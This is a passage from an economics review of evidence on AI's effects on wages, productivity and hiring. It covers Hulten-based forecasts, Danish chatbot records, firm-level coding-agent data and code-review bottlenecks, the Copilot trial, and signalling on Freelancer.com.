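| Group | Share of people | Effect of wages alone | With the extra tax | With tax and subsidy |
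|---|---|---|---|---|
| No college with or without the subsidy | 52.8% | +9.5 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| College only with the subsidy | 2.5% | −4.2 | −13.4 | +1.5 |
| College only without the subsidy | 0.3% | −46.7 | −57.1 | −53.0 |
| College with or without the subsidy | 44.4% | −7.7 | −18.2 | +0.4 |

The subsidy is worth 18,600 dollars to people who attend college either way, which is the difference between the last two columns. Wages fall by 7,700 dollars for this group and rise by 9,500 dollars for people who never attend, so the wage gap between the groups narrows by 17,200 dollars, or 92 percent of the subsidy. The comparison is rough because the two groups also differ in ability. The subsidy leads a few people to skip college because work without a degree now pays better.

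The first and last rows describe people whose choices the subsidy did not change, but their earnings changed too. Heckman and colleagues warn that neither group can serve as a control group in a before-and-after comparison. The same problem arises when economists compare workers who use AI with workers who don't.

The most important assumption is how easily employers can replace graduates with non-graduates. If the two were almost interchangeable, extra graduates would hardly affect relative wages, k would be close to zero, and the simple estimate of 5.3 percent would be nearly right. Economists can test this assumption by checking whether the model predicts relative wages in a place or period when the number of graduates jumped, using data that weren't used to build the model. The short-run result also depends on students foreseeing the change in wages, which economists could check by asking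 students what they expect to earn. Heckman and colleagues found large gaps between the two kinds of estimate under several other parameter values and tax schedules, but they ran all these checks in the same model.

### How one assumption can decide the result

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulated a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. The market has 300 human job seekers and 25 firms, and an AI worker costs 70 percent of a human wage. When AI makes production cheaper, firms expand. The size of the expansion depends on the elasticity of demand for their products, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent.

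| Elasticity of demand | Increase in unemployment (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.2 | 6.3 to 8.0 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 3.5 to 4.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.3 to 1.2 |
| 8 | 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.7 |

When firms could not create any new positions, unemployment rose by 23.7 percentage points. The confidence intervals reflect only chance differences between runs of the simulation, not uncertainty about the realistic elasticity, which matters far more. Fofanah calls the parameters stylized and doesn't offer the results as forecasts. The model also holds wages fixed, so it excludes the response that mattered most in the tuition study.

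Economists can do better by estimating such parameters from records of real transactions. A structural model of the freelancing site Freelancer.com does this for AI-written cover letters. Sometimes economists can measure the response instead of modelling it, as Egger and colleagues did with local prices in Kenya.

### Adding up task savings

For a whole economy, many forecasts rely on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Hulten's theorem concerns an economy with competitive, efficient markets. If one activity becomes slightly more productive, total output rises by approximately the size of the improvement multiplied by the activity's weight in the economy. For an industry, the weight is its sales divided by gross domestic product (GDP). For tasks, economists use the share of total production costs:

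Percentage gain in output ≈ tasks' share of costs × percentage saving on those tasks

Suppose AI cuts costs by 25 percent on tasks worth 5 percent of output. The gain is about 1.25 percent (0.05 × 0.25). Of every 100 dollars' worth of labour and capital, these tasks used to take 5 dollars' worth and now take 3.75, which leaves 1.25 to produce something else.

Economists can do this calculation without knowing how prices respond. When the illustrators' price falls, they lose on each picture exactly what their customers save, so total income doesn't change. People and capital may also move between industries, but if they were already in their best uses, small moves add little to output. Economists can therefore use the theorem to estimate the effect on the whole economy, but not to work out who gains.

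The result is accurate only for small changes. The next table shows how much the cost of producing the economy's whole output falls when tasks worth 5 percent of that output become cheaper.

| Saving on the tasks | Hulten's approximation | Tasks needed in fixed proportions | Spending shares stay constant | Tasks easily replace others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.25% | 1.25% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 10.9% | 31.0% |

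The last column assumes an elasticity of substitution of 2. How the economy reorganizes hardly matters with a 25 percent saving, but it matters a great deal with a 90 percent saving, because firms may redesign their work around the cheap tasks. If they can't, those tasks shrink to about half a percent of costs, and reducing their cost further achieves almost nothing.

### Acemoglu's forecast and its critics

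Daron Acemoglu applied the theorem to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He estimated the gain in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, over ten years:

- AI could help with about 20 percent of tasks, and using it would be profitable within ten years for 23 percent of those. That leaves 4.6 percent of tasks.
- AI saves 27 percent of the labour cost of a task. Labour makes up a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving is 14.4 percent.
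- The gain is 0.046 × 0.144, or about 0.66 percent over the decade.

The 27 percent is the average of two results from individual-level trials, a 40 percent saving of time in a writing experiment and a 14 percent gain among customer-support agents. Acemoglu then lowered the total to about 0.53 percent because he expects AI to help less with harder tasks. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) contrasts his forecast of less than 0.07 percentage points a year with one by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

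Critics mostly accept the formula but dispute its inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same approach with other published estimates and obtained gains of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. They disagree with Acemoglu mainly about how many tasks AI can help with and how many of those will be worth automating. His figure for the share worth automating, 23 percent, comes from research on computer vision, and it should rise as AI becomes cheaper. The customer-support agents used an AI assistant from 2020 and 2021, and the writers used ChatGPT in early 2023, both far less capable than current systems. Because the inputs are multiplied together, modest disagreements about each one can change the result a lot. Doubling all three inputs (the share of tasks AI can help with, the share of those worth automating and the saving on each) would raise the ten-year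 gain from 0.66 to 5.3 percent.

Another objection is that the sum covers only savings on existing tasks and leaves out new products and faster scientific research, which could make the true gain much larger. The sum can also overstate the gain. If AI makes it cheaper for rival firms to advertise, they may advertise more, and the time saved then produces nothing that consumers value.

Acemoglu's low figure therefore depends mainly on his estimate that AI will be worth using for fewer than one task in twenty. Economists can test this estimate by recording which tasks people use AI for and how much time they save. They also need to check whether the saved time produces anything, because the theorem assumes it does.

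### Earnings and hours in Denmark

Danish records provide some of the best evidence so far. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including software development, teaching and accounting. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024. They then used a method called difference-in-differences to compare how the earnings of chatbot users and non-users had changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

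Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who reported saving more than an hour a day. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots also did not change their total hours by more than 2 percent relative to others. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 percent more than similar non-users without such encouragement, and other users earned about 4 percent more, but these gaps already existed before ChatGPT.

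By December 2024, users did differ from non-users in one outcome, having moved into new occupations more often. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, but too few switched to affect the average. Chatbots may have helped them change occupation, or people in a new occupation may find chatbots more useful.

These findings are compatible with a gain in productivity. An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put average time savings at 3 percent. The 11 occupations account for about 20 percent of all earnings in Denmark, so even if every worker in them saved that much, the saving would be 0.6 percent of the national wage bill. Labour makes up a little over half of costs, so by Hulten's theorem output would rise by about a third of a percent. That would be half of Acemoglu's ten-year forecast after only two years,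 but too little to show up clearly in anyone's pay. The benefits could also have gone to employers or customers. Humlum and Vestergaard had company accounts only up to 2022, so they could not check whether output had risen.

In their survey, 85 percent of users said they spent time saved by chatbots on other tasks, and fewer than 10 percent took more breaks or leisure. Some of the other work exists only because of AI. About 35 percent of the new AI-related tasks that workers described involved checking AI output or making sure its use followed the rules. Ten percent of teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work because of AI, mostly from monitoring and responding to students' use of it. Adding up users' time savings leaves out the extra work that AI creates for non-users.

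### The missing intercept

The Danish comparison of chatbot users with non-users leaves out any effect that chatbots have on both groups equally, just as a comparison between towns would leave out the effect of a national price war. Economists call this common effect the missing intercept. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that it must be small, because chatbot users and the firms that employ them can affect others in the labour market only if their own pay or employment changes.

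An invented example shows why a study needs to compare workplaces as well as workers. Suppose half of all firms adopt AI and need 10 percent fewer staff. The workers they let go find jobs elsewhere, and the extra competition lowers everyone's wages. Comparing workers would show no effect, because wages have fallen equally for users and non-users, but comparing workplaces would show that adopting firms now employ fewer people than the rest. Finding no difference in either comparison is therefore much stronger evidence that AI has had little effect than finding none between workers alone.

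Both comparisons can still miss an effect. Suppose adopting firms need a tenth fewer staff for each sale but also win customers from their rivals, so that their own sales rise by 5.3 percent and their rivals' sales fall by 5.3 percent. Employment then falls by about 5 percent in both groups, and the difference between them is zero. The two falls would have to match by coincidence, and Humlum and Vestergaard use a model linking the two comparisons to rule out large hidden effects, under assumptions about labour demand that they consider reasonable. They also found that the 11 occupations kept a steady 20 percent share of the country's total hours. If employment in them had fallen by 5 percent with no change elsewhere, the share would have dropped to about 19 percent.

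They also asked workers directly, and 99.5 percent of non-users said chatbots had not affected their earnings. This is weaker evidence, since people rarely know about a pay rise they would have received without chatbots.

Firms might also respond to AI before they adopt it. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up about 8 percent of employment in these occupations. Their share fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024, but not noticeably faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that adoption can explain at most 0.14 points of the decline, and suggest that the wider economy or hiring freezes in anticipation of AI may explain the rest. If firms without chatbots stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon, that effect of AI could not be detected by comparing adopters with non-adopters.

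Economists could detect some of these common effects by comparing local labour markets with high and low chatbot use, if other differences between the areas do not explain the results.

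## Do individual productivity gains carry over to firms and industries?

Most trials of individuals find that AI makes people more productive. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites a review in which most effects fall between 15 and 50 percent. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) reports that a coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26 percent on average in randomized experiments with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and elsewhere, though results differed widely between experiments. METR's first trial, in early 2025, found that AI made experienced developers 19 percent slower. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a 6 percent speedup across the whole sample in METR's second trial. Even with an accurate figure for one developer, an employer could not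 tell how much more software the firm would finish if every developer had the tool.

### Code output and finished work at 718 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies this question using records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms and about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026. The firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at each adopter with changes over the same months at firms that adopted later or never. This applies the Danish chatbot study's difference-in-differences method to firms.

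The study covers two generations of tools: assistants, which suggest code as an engineer types or answer questions in a chat window, and agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. The records cover several stages of writing code. An engineer saves a small change as a commit, then bundles related changes into a pull request, which colleagues review before it joins the product. Firms list the work they want done in a program called Jira, where an entry, or "issue", counts as resolved once its code is in use.

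| Outcome | Effect of assistants | Effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Resolved issues and completed projects | Small, not significant | Small, not significant |

For agents, the estimates ruled out a rise in finished work of more than 12 percent, but not a smaller one. An 8 percent rise, for example, would fit the data and would mean that firms turned about a third of their extra pull requests into extra finished work. A count of issues would also understate firms' progress if they took on bigger jobs after adopting agents. Chen and Stratton checked for this by using machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average predicted time.

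Firms also did not clearly use the gains to produce the same software with fewer people. For agents, Chen and Stratton ruled out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in total employment. Their estimate for engineers is much less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8 percent. The study could therefore have missed a firm cutting its engineers by 10 percent and finishing as much as before, with each remaining engineer finishing 11 percent more.

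The estimated effects are larger in a revision dated 14 November 2026, which covers 655 firms and extends the data to August 2026, according to Woodruff (2026) in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 44 percent, pull requests by 35.7 percent and resolved issues by 13.7 percent, though the last result is borderline. Given the new estimate for resolved issues, the August paper's ceiling of 12 percent no longer holds. The estimates may be larger because agents improved in the added months or engineers learned to use them better, but the set of firms also changed. Resolved issues still grew less than two-fifths as much as pull requests.

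### How code review becomes a bottleneck

Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review. Agents help engineers open more pull requests, and a colleague has to approve each one. The pull requests also need more work. After adoption, reviewers sent back a larger share for revision and wrote more comments on each. According to Woodruff's account of the November figures, a pull request waited 59.9 percent longer for a reviewer, and the review took 58.5 percent longer.

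Firms can't easily solve this by hiring, because people who already knew the code carried out 82.8 percent of the reviews, and a new employee takes time to learn it. Firms seem to have moved existing engineers from writing code to reviewing it. The November revision estimates that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7 percent and labour spent on review rose by 43.4 percent.

A hypothetical team of 100 developers illustrates how these changes limit output. Each developer opens one pull request a week, and the reviewers together have 110 hours a week for reviews.

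| Who has an agent | Pull requests opened | Hours to review each | Pull requests finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| One developer | 100.23 | 1 | 100.23 |
| Everybody | 123 | 1 | 110 |
| Everybody, with drafts that need more review | 123 | 1.2 | 92 |

As with the analysts whose manager could check only twelve reports, an individual-level trial would overstate the team's gain. It would measure the single developer's 23 percent gain, but the team finishes only 10 percent more when everybody has an agent. If the drafts also take a fifth longer to review, the team finishes less than it did without AI, unless developers spend some coding time on reviews. Many trials would miss even more of the problem because they count code or completed drafts, including poor drafts that reviewers reject and that add nothing to the finished product.

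Waiting times can grow much faster than the workload. In the simplest model of a queue, with one reviewer and requests that arrive at random, the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the length of a review, where u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. A 23 percent increase in requests raises the wait from 1.5 reviews to 2.8 if the reviewer was busy 60 percent of the time, and from 4 reviews to about 60 if the reviewer was busy 80 percent of the time. But as long as u stays below 1, reviewers eventually get to everything, so a longer wait delays finished work without reducing the amount finished each week. There is a lasting loss only if reviewers reach their limit or developers write less code in order to review more.

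Faster review might not be better. Woodruff notes that bug reports per developer did not change significantly after adoption, and argues that reviewers were catching the faults in the extra code. A firm that approved pull requests automatically would resolve more issues, but some of those faults would reach customers.

The bottleneck may also ease as AI takes over more of the reviewing. In the November revision, 79.1 percent of firms had adopted AI review tools, though people still did most of the reviewing. Chen and Stratton's model projects that software output will rise 57.8 percent by 2031 and then level off if review continues at its current pace, and 341.4 percent if review speeds up as much as coding. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers in which 45 percent called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in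 delivering software and 47 percent said their organizations relied on AI agents to review code that those agents had written. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in the finding about review capacity.

### From lines of code to released software

Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. These are the estimated effects of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended:

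| Outcome | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Software releases | 1.3 |

These effects are much larger than those in the Jellyfish data. One reason is that Demirer and colleagues followed individuals who used the tools, whereas a firm that adopts a tool also employs people who rarely use it. Their code data also come mostly from public projects, where review may be lighter than in a company.

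They explain the shrinking gains with a model in which people must add their own work at every stage. The elasticity of substitution measures how well more of one input can make up for a shortage of another, and they estimate it at 0.25, which is low. If AI-generated code (A) and human effort (H) are equally important and both start at 1, this implies

Output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)<sup>−1/3</sup>

This example uses equal weights for simplicity. With human effort unchanged, doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26 percent. If that 21 percent gain passes through a second stage of the same kind, it shrinks to 9 percent. Better models would therefore raise final output only slightly unless they also took over some of the later stages, which the newest agents have begun to do.

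### What the missing randomization leaves open

Researchers can randomize AI access among workers, but *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) explains that equivalent experiments among firms are rarely feasible. Chen and Stratton therefore have to assume that firms that adopted AI would otherwise have followed the same path as other firms. They argue this is plausible because legal approval, security checks and pilots take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that have little to do with growth.

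The assumption could still fail. A firm might buy agents just as it starts a large new product. Its engineers would write more code right away and resolve the related issues months later, which would look like a bottleneck even if reviewers had plenty of time. Firms may also change their rules around the time they adopt agents for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a general tightening of security, and the resulting delays would not be part of the effect of AI. Delays from rules made in response to AI would be part of it. For example, one engineer told Chen and Stratton that AI-generated code had caused outages, after which the company required a senior colleague to approve such code.

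Engineers at firms that have not adopted AI may use it privately, which would make the estimates too small. Demirer and colleagues avoid this problem by using controls from a year earlier, though they must then assume that the two years were otherwise alike. Woodruff points out that Jellyfish's customers may not be typical, since firms that pay to monitor their engineering are probably better organized than average.

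The gap between code and finished work is harder to attribute to other causes than either estimate alone, because something like a booming business would raise both. The most serious alternative explanation is that finished work takes time to catch up. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied older forms of industrial AI in American factories, using data from 2017 and 2021, and found that productivity fell at first and improved later. Unfinished goods also piled up after adoption, much like pull requests waiting for review. Estimates from the first year or two after adoption may therefore understate the long-run effect.

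The missing intercept is a problem here too, since comparing firms leaves out any effect that adopters and non-adopters have in common.

### Microsoft's Copilot trial

The Copilot trial by Dillon and colleagues found that workers spent less time on email, but it found no change in meetings. The trial assigned some licences at random, but only a small fraction of each firm's workforce had one. Between September 2023 and October 2024, each of the 66 firms could buy at most 300 licences and had to distribute at least 50 of them by lottery. For the median worker, 11.9 percent of close coworkers had Copilot.

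Dillon and colleagues estimate that access to Copilot saved workers an average of 1.3 hours a week on email. Among those who used it in at least half of the weeks because they had been given access, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours, or 31 percent. This second estimate credits the whole saving to regular users, so it is too high if occasional users also saved time. Users also gained about four more hours a week of uninterrupted time, but they did not write significantly more documents, so it is unclear what they did with it.

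The result for meetings could hide a real effect. Suppose a Copilot user's summaries let her team shorten its weekly meeting from 60 minutes to 45. Her colleagues without Copilot save the same 15 minutes, so comparing her with them shows no difference. The comparison would show a difference if she skipped the meeting and read the summary instead. For email, the trial could exaggerate the time saved. If users sent longer messages because AI made them easy to write, the colleagues they are compared with would spend more time reading.

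The comparison between workers with more and fewer Copilot users around them might have detected some of these effects. It showed no significant differences, but the lottery did not fully determine how many of a worker's colleagues had Copilot. Firms could hand out some licences as they liked, and may have favoured certain kinds of team. Each worker's own access was still random within each group, so the estimates for each group are sound, but a difference between the groups could reflect the teams' work as well as how many colleagues had Copilot.

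The comparison is even less informative about full adoption. Suppose a five-person team can replace a meeting only if everyone has Copilot, and that access is spread at random. At the median saturation, all four of a user's colleagues would have it in about one case in 5,000. That would rise to about one in 50 in the group with more access, where the average share was 37 percent, and to two in three at 90 percent saturation. A benefit of this kind would rarely appear during the trial but would be common after a full rollout.

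Patterns of use suggest that such benefits may exist. In firms where few people used Copilot, those who did were more likely to use it for email and less likely to use it in Teams, Microsoft's meeting program. Dillon and colleagues suggest that the meeting tools may be more valuable when several people have them. A worker's firm also predicted her use far better than her earlier habits did. At the firm with the lowest use, people with access used Copilot in 6.3 percent of weeks, compared with 75 percent at the highest. If training or management caused this difference, a firm that reorganized work around Copilot could get results that would not appear in a trial that randomly gave access to scattered employees.

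Assigning AI to whole teams solves part of the problem, because the comparison then includes any effect that teammates have on each other. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble worked on real product ideas, alone or in teams, with or without AI. Individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it. But the experiment measured the quality of proposals, and a firm can develop only a limited number of them. AI mainly improved the ideas, while people's judgement remained valuable for choosing among them. As with code review, choosing could become the bottleneck if every employee produced better proposals.

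### Sales won from rivals

A firm's extra output may also come at other firms' expense. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Firm Productivity*, report experiments at a large online retailer that sells across borders. Between September 2023 and June 2024, the retailer added generative AI to seven parts of its service. In all but one of the experiments, it randomly chose which consumers got the new version. In the other, it randomized products.

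| Use of AI | Effect |
|---|---|
| Chatbot that answers questions before a purchase | Sales up by as much as 16.3% |
| Search queries and product descriptions | Sales up by about 2–3% |
| Advertising | No detectable effect on sales |
| Disputes over card payments | Success rate up 15% |
| Translation of live chats | Customer satisfaction up 5.2% |

The chatbot's large effect was measured against having no customer support, so a shop that already has good human support should expect a smaller one. Fang and colleagues add up the four uses that raised sales and estimate a gain of about $5 per consumer per year. They treat higher sales as higher productivity because prices and the retailer's inputs stayed the same.

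More consumers made a purchase, but spending per order did not rise. Returns did not rise and ratings did not fall. Fang and colleagues conclude that AI made shopping easier and expanded the market. The evidence supports this for the retailer's own market, but the retailer's records don't show what the same consumers bought elsewhere. Someone who buys a lamp because a chatbot answered her question might otherwise have bought no lamp, or bought one from a competitor. She would be just as satisfied in either case, so returns and ratings can't distinguish between the two.

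Suppose two equal retailers each sell 100 dollars' worth of goods per consumer, and a chatbot raises sales at one of them to 116. Of the extra 16 dollars, 12 come from the rival and 4 are new spending. If the rival then introduces the same chatbot, it wins back 12 dollars and adds 4 of its own, and each retailer sells 104. More generally, if a trial finds a gain g and a share δ of it comes from rivals, universal adoption raises industry sales by

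(1 − δ) × g

A 16.3 percent gain would become about 8 percent if half of it came from rivals, and zero if all of it did. This assumes that the tools work equally well everywhere and that prices do not change.

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the long-run effect depends on whether the gains from different uses of AI reinforce each other or "industry-wide adoption offsets them through intensified competition". They also found larger gains among less experienced consumers, which suggests that AI removed obstacles to buying, though those consumers may be the easiest to win from a rival. Consumers could benefit even if industry sales stayed the same, because they would find products more easily and might pay less as retailers competed.

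App stores offer a view of a whole industry. Demirer and colleagues tracked four app stores and found more new apps since mid-2025, with a sharp rise at Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store and little change at SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase at any of the four, and a growing share failed to attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them; the data don't show which. In either case, a trial that counted apps per developer would have measured a gain that has not yet reached users. Demirer and colleagues also cite a study of a stock-image marketplace where a large influx of new pictures displaced established sellers.

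### Measuring value when people change tasks

People with AI also choose different work, so researchers must decide which tasks to measure. METR (2026) distinguishes three kinds of uplift. Uplift on old tasks compares how long people take, with and without AI, to do the tasks that filled a typical day before they had it. Uplift on new tasks makes the same comparison for the tasks they choose once they have AI. Uplift in value compares the value of everything they produce before and after they get AI, allowing for the change in tasks.

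In METR's example, an engineer works eight hours a day. Before AI, she writes four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request, and she now writes four documents and eight pull requests.

| Kind of uplift | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On old tasks | 8 hours ÷ 6 hours | 33% |
| In value | √(4 × 8) ÷ √(4 × 4) | 41% |
| On new tasks | 12 hours ÷ 8 hours | 50% |

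The middle row assumes that the value of her day is the square root of documents times pull requests. If she starts out spending five hours on each and AI makes pull requests five times as fast, the three figures spread out to 67, 124 and 200 percent. Under simplifying assumptions, the old tasks always give the lowest figure and the new tasks the highest. The old tasks leave out the benefit of moving to work that AI has sped up. The new tasks include work that wasn't worth the time it used to take, so valuing it at its old hours overstates the gain. Economists have long known the same problem from measuring inflation, where the answer depends on whether they price last year's purchases or this year's.

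Measures of uplift can differ enormously when people take on what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which they do only because AI has made them quick. Suppose an engineer spends 39 hours a week on work that AI does not speed up, and one hour making a personal app that would have taken 100 hours without AI. Her uplift is zero on her old mix of tasks but 248 percent on her new mix, which would have taken 139 hours without AI. If the app is worth as much to her as two hours of ordinary work, her uplift in value is 2.5 percent.

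Engineers seem to be changing tasks in this way. In the survey behind *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), respondents said they used coding agents largely for work outside their usual tasks, including jobs they would otherwise have put off. Those who complained of worthless output and those who didn't both reported saving a median of nine hours in the past week. The question about time saved covered only the respondent's own tool, so it left out time spent on colleagues' AI-generated material, which is a spillover.

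Tamkin and McCrory estimate that the Claude chatbot could raise productivity across the economy by about 17 percent. They calculated that people used Claude for 11 percent of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it made those tasks five times as fast. Their weights reflect how people worked before AI, which by METR's ordering should make the estimate too low. METR still thinks the estimate is probably too high, because the fivefold speedup comes from the requests people chose to give Claude. A translator might use Claude for routine paragraphs and translate the difficult ones herself, so the speedup would not apply to all her translation.

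Windfall Trust's *Brief #11* objects that the categories are already narrow, and that chatbots can handle translation and memo writing from start to finish. Evidence on how much of the work in each category people give to AI would settle this. The newsletter also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord criticized METR's assumptions about how people value their work. METR's economists agreed that the assumptions were simplified, but replied that their main conclusion holds under broader assumptions.

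In practice, the ordering can fail, as METR acknowledges. It depends on people knowing how much AI helps with each task, but METR (2026) reports that participants in its first trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. People may also use AI on unsuitable tasks in order to learn, or because an employer rewards them for it. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) models a single person choosing how to divide a fixed amount of time, so it can give the value of AI to one engineer while other people's output stays the same. If thousands of engineers move to the same tasks that take little time with AI, the value of each result may fall. An app that is worth two hours' work to its maker today could be worth much less to her when anyone can make a similar one in an hour.

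## What happens to an AI advantage in hiring when most applicants have it?

Early users of AI may lose their advantage in hiring once most application letters are polished and employers give polish less weight. Records from Freelancer.com, a large online labour market, show part of this process.

### Costly signals

Economists call a carefully written application letter a costly signal, following a theory that Michael Spence published in 1973. Employers cannot see ability directly, so they look for something that able applicants do and others don't. The signal must take more effort for less able people, or they would send it too.

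Suppose ten people, five able and five less able, apply for a job worth 100 dollars to whoever gets it. Tailoring a letter to the job takes effort equivalent to 5 dollars for an able applicant and 25 dollars for a less able one. The employer picks at random among the applicants who send tailored letters. If only the able applicants send them, each has a one-in-five chance of getting the job. That chance is worth 20 dollars, more than the 5 dollars of effort. A less able applicant who also tailored her letter would have a one-in-six chance, worth about 17 dollars, less than her 25 dollars of effort. So only able applicants tailor their letters, and the employer always hires one of them.

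Then an AI tool appears that writes tailored letters for nothing.

| Who has AI | Able applicant's chance | Less able applicant's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20% | 0% |
| One less able applicant | 16.7% | 16.7% for her, 0% for the other four |
| Everybody | 10% | 10% |

A trial that gave the tool to one randomly chosen applicant per job would find that it raised a less able applicant's chance of being hired by 16.7 percentage points. It would find no gain for able applicants, who tailor their letters anyway, so the average gain would be about 8 points. The global treatment effect on the average applicant's chance is zero, because there is still only one job. But when everyone has the tool, each able applicant's chance falls by 10 points, each less able applicant's rises by 10, and the employer hires an able worker only half the time.

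### The AI Bid Writer

On 19 April 2023, Freelancer.com launched the AI Bid Writer, which writes a cover letter for a specific job in one click. Only workers on the Plus plan ($8.95 a month) or a higher one could use it. Employers could not see who had access or which letters came from the tool. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied 5.8 million applications to 114,244 jobs in web programming and internet marketing from January to September 2023, an average of 51 applications per job.

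They measured tailoring by how closely the distinctive words in a letter matched those in the job post. Before the launch, applicants whose letters were one standard deviation more tailored were 17 percent more likely to win the job. After the launch, workers with access to the tool sent 85 percent of all applications. They used it for about a fifth of these, or 16.8 percent of all applications.

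The platform did not assign access at random, so Cui and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare 3,853 workers who had access with 14,395 who did not. Access raised the average tailoring of a worker's letters by 0.16 standard deviations, and using the tool raised it by 1.31. Workers whose earlier letters were generic improved the most. Access also raised the chance that an employer would contact an applicant for a private chat (a callback) by 0.38 percentage points from a base of 7.37 percent, a relative increase of 5.2 percent.

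Cui and colleagues call the callback result suggestive rather than robust. It is significant at the 5 percent level but not at the 1 percent level, and it does not hold under plausible departures from the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier, which may have helped one group more. The estimate doubles to 0.78 points if the analysis does not adjust for GPT-4.

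Meanwhile, tailoring lost much of its value across the market. The boost to callback chances from a given increase in tailoring fell by 51.8 percent, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The decline began in the first month and lasted for the rest of the study. The reward fell at every level of tailoring, so the decline was not just a result of letters bunching together at the top of the scale.

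The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 69.8 percent for letters written with the tool and by 35.8 percent for the rest. The tool therefore seems to have also hurt applicants who tailored their own letters, although some of the other letters may have been written with ChatGPT. Employers who had hired on the platform shortly before the launch discounted tailoring more than newcomers did (by 51.0 against 28.5 percent), perhaps because they noticed how the applications had changed.

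Employers seem to have turned to workers' track records instead. The link between callbacks and the platform's reputation score, which summarizes past work and reviews, grew 22 percent stronger. Cui and colleagues found no discernible change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or completed work, or in the wages that workers asked for and received.

### Who gained and who lost

Access still helped applicants even though tailoring had lost half its value. It added 0.021 to a letter's tailoring score, which runs from 0 to 1. That much extra tailoring went with a rise in the chance of a callback of about 0.08 points before the launch and about 0.04 points afterwards. The comparison between workers with and without access measures only how far users were ahead of non-users after the market had changed, so whatever both groups lost as employers discounted letters cancels out.

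The same arithmetic casts doubt on the size of the 5.2 percent gain, because tailoring accounts for only about a tenth of the estimated 0.38 points. The tool may have improved letters in ways that word matching doesn't capture, but employers' increased emphasis on reputation could also explain much of the gain. Workers with access already had better reputations, averaging 0.77 against 0.59, and the reward for each full point of reputation rose by 1.3 percentage points. That alone would widen the gap between the groups by about 0.23 points. Cui and colleagues think the market-wide changes plausibly affected both groups alike, because the groups had similar letters and success rates before the launch, but this argument doesn't cover reputation. The tool's effect could also explain some of the apparent change in employers' preferences. If it helped its users, who had better reputations, employers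 would appear to care more about reputation even if they didn't.

If the total number of callbacks stayed the same, any gain for one group was a loss for the other. Workers with access sent 85 percent of applications. If the 0.38-point difference is taken at face value and both groups would otherwise have had a callback rate of 7.37 percent, the rate for workers with access would have risen by only 0.06 points, while the rate for everyone else would have fallen by 0.32. Most of the difference would then be a loss to workers without access, not a gain to those with it.

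The evidence for such redistribution is incomplete. The French job-placement trial included areas without the programme, which made it possible to measure how much untreated people had lost, but there was no comparable market without the AI Bid Writer. Hiring was stable before and after the launch, but something else could have offset an effect of the tool. Cui and colleagues report the share of jobs with at least one interview, not the total number of callbacks. The weight of reputation in job offers did not increase significantly, so the evidence that established workers took callbacks from newcomers is stronger than the evidence that they took jobs.

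### A simulated market without signals

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) asked what would happen if employers could learn nothing from letters. They used records of 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 small coding jobs on the same platform, from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model scored a large sample of the letters, mainly on how well each one addressed the job.

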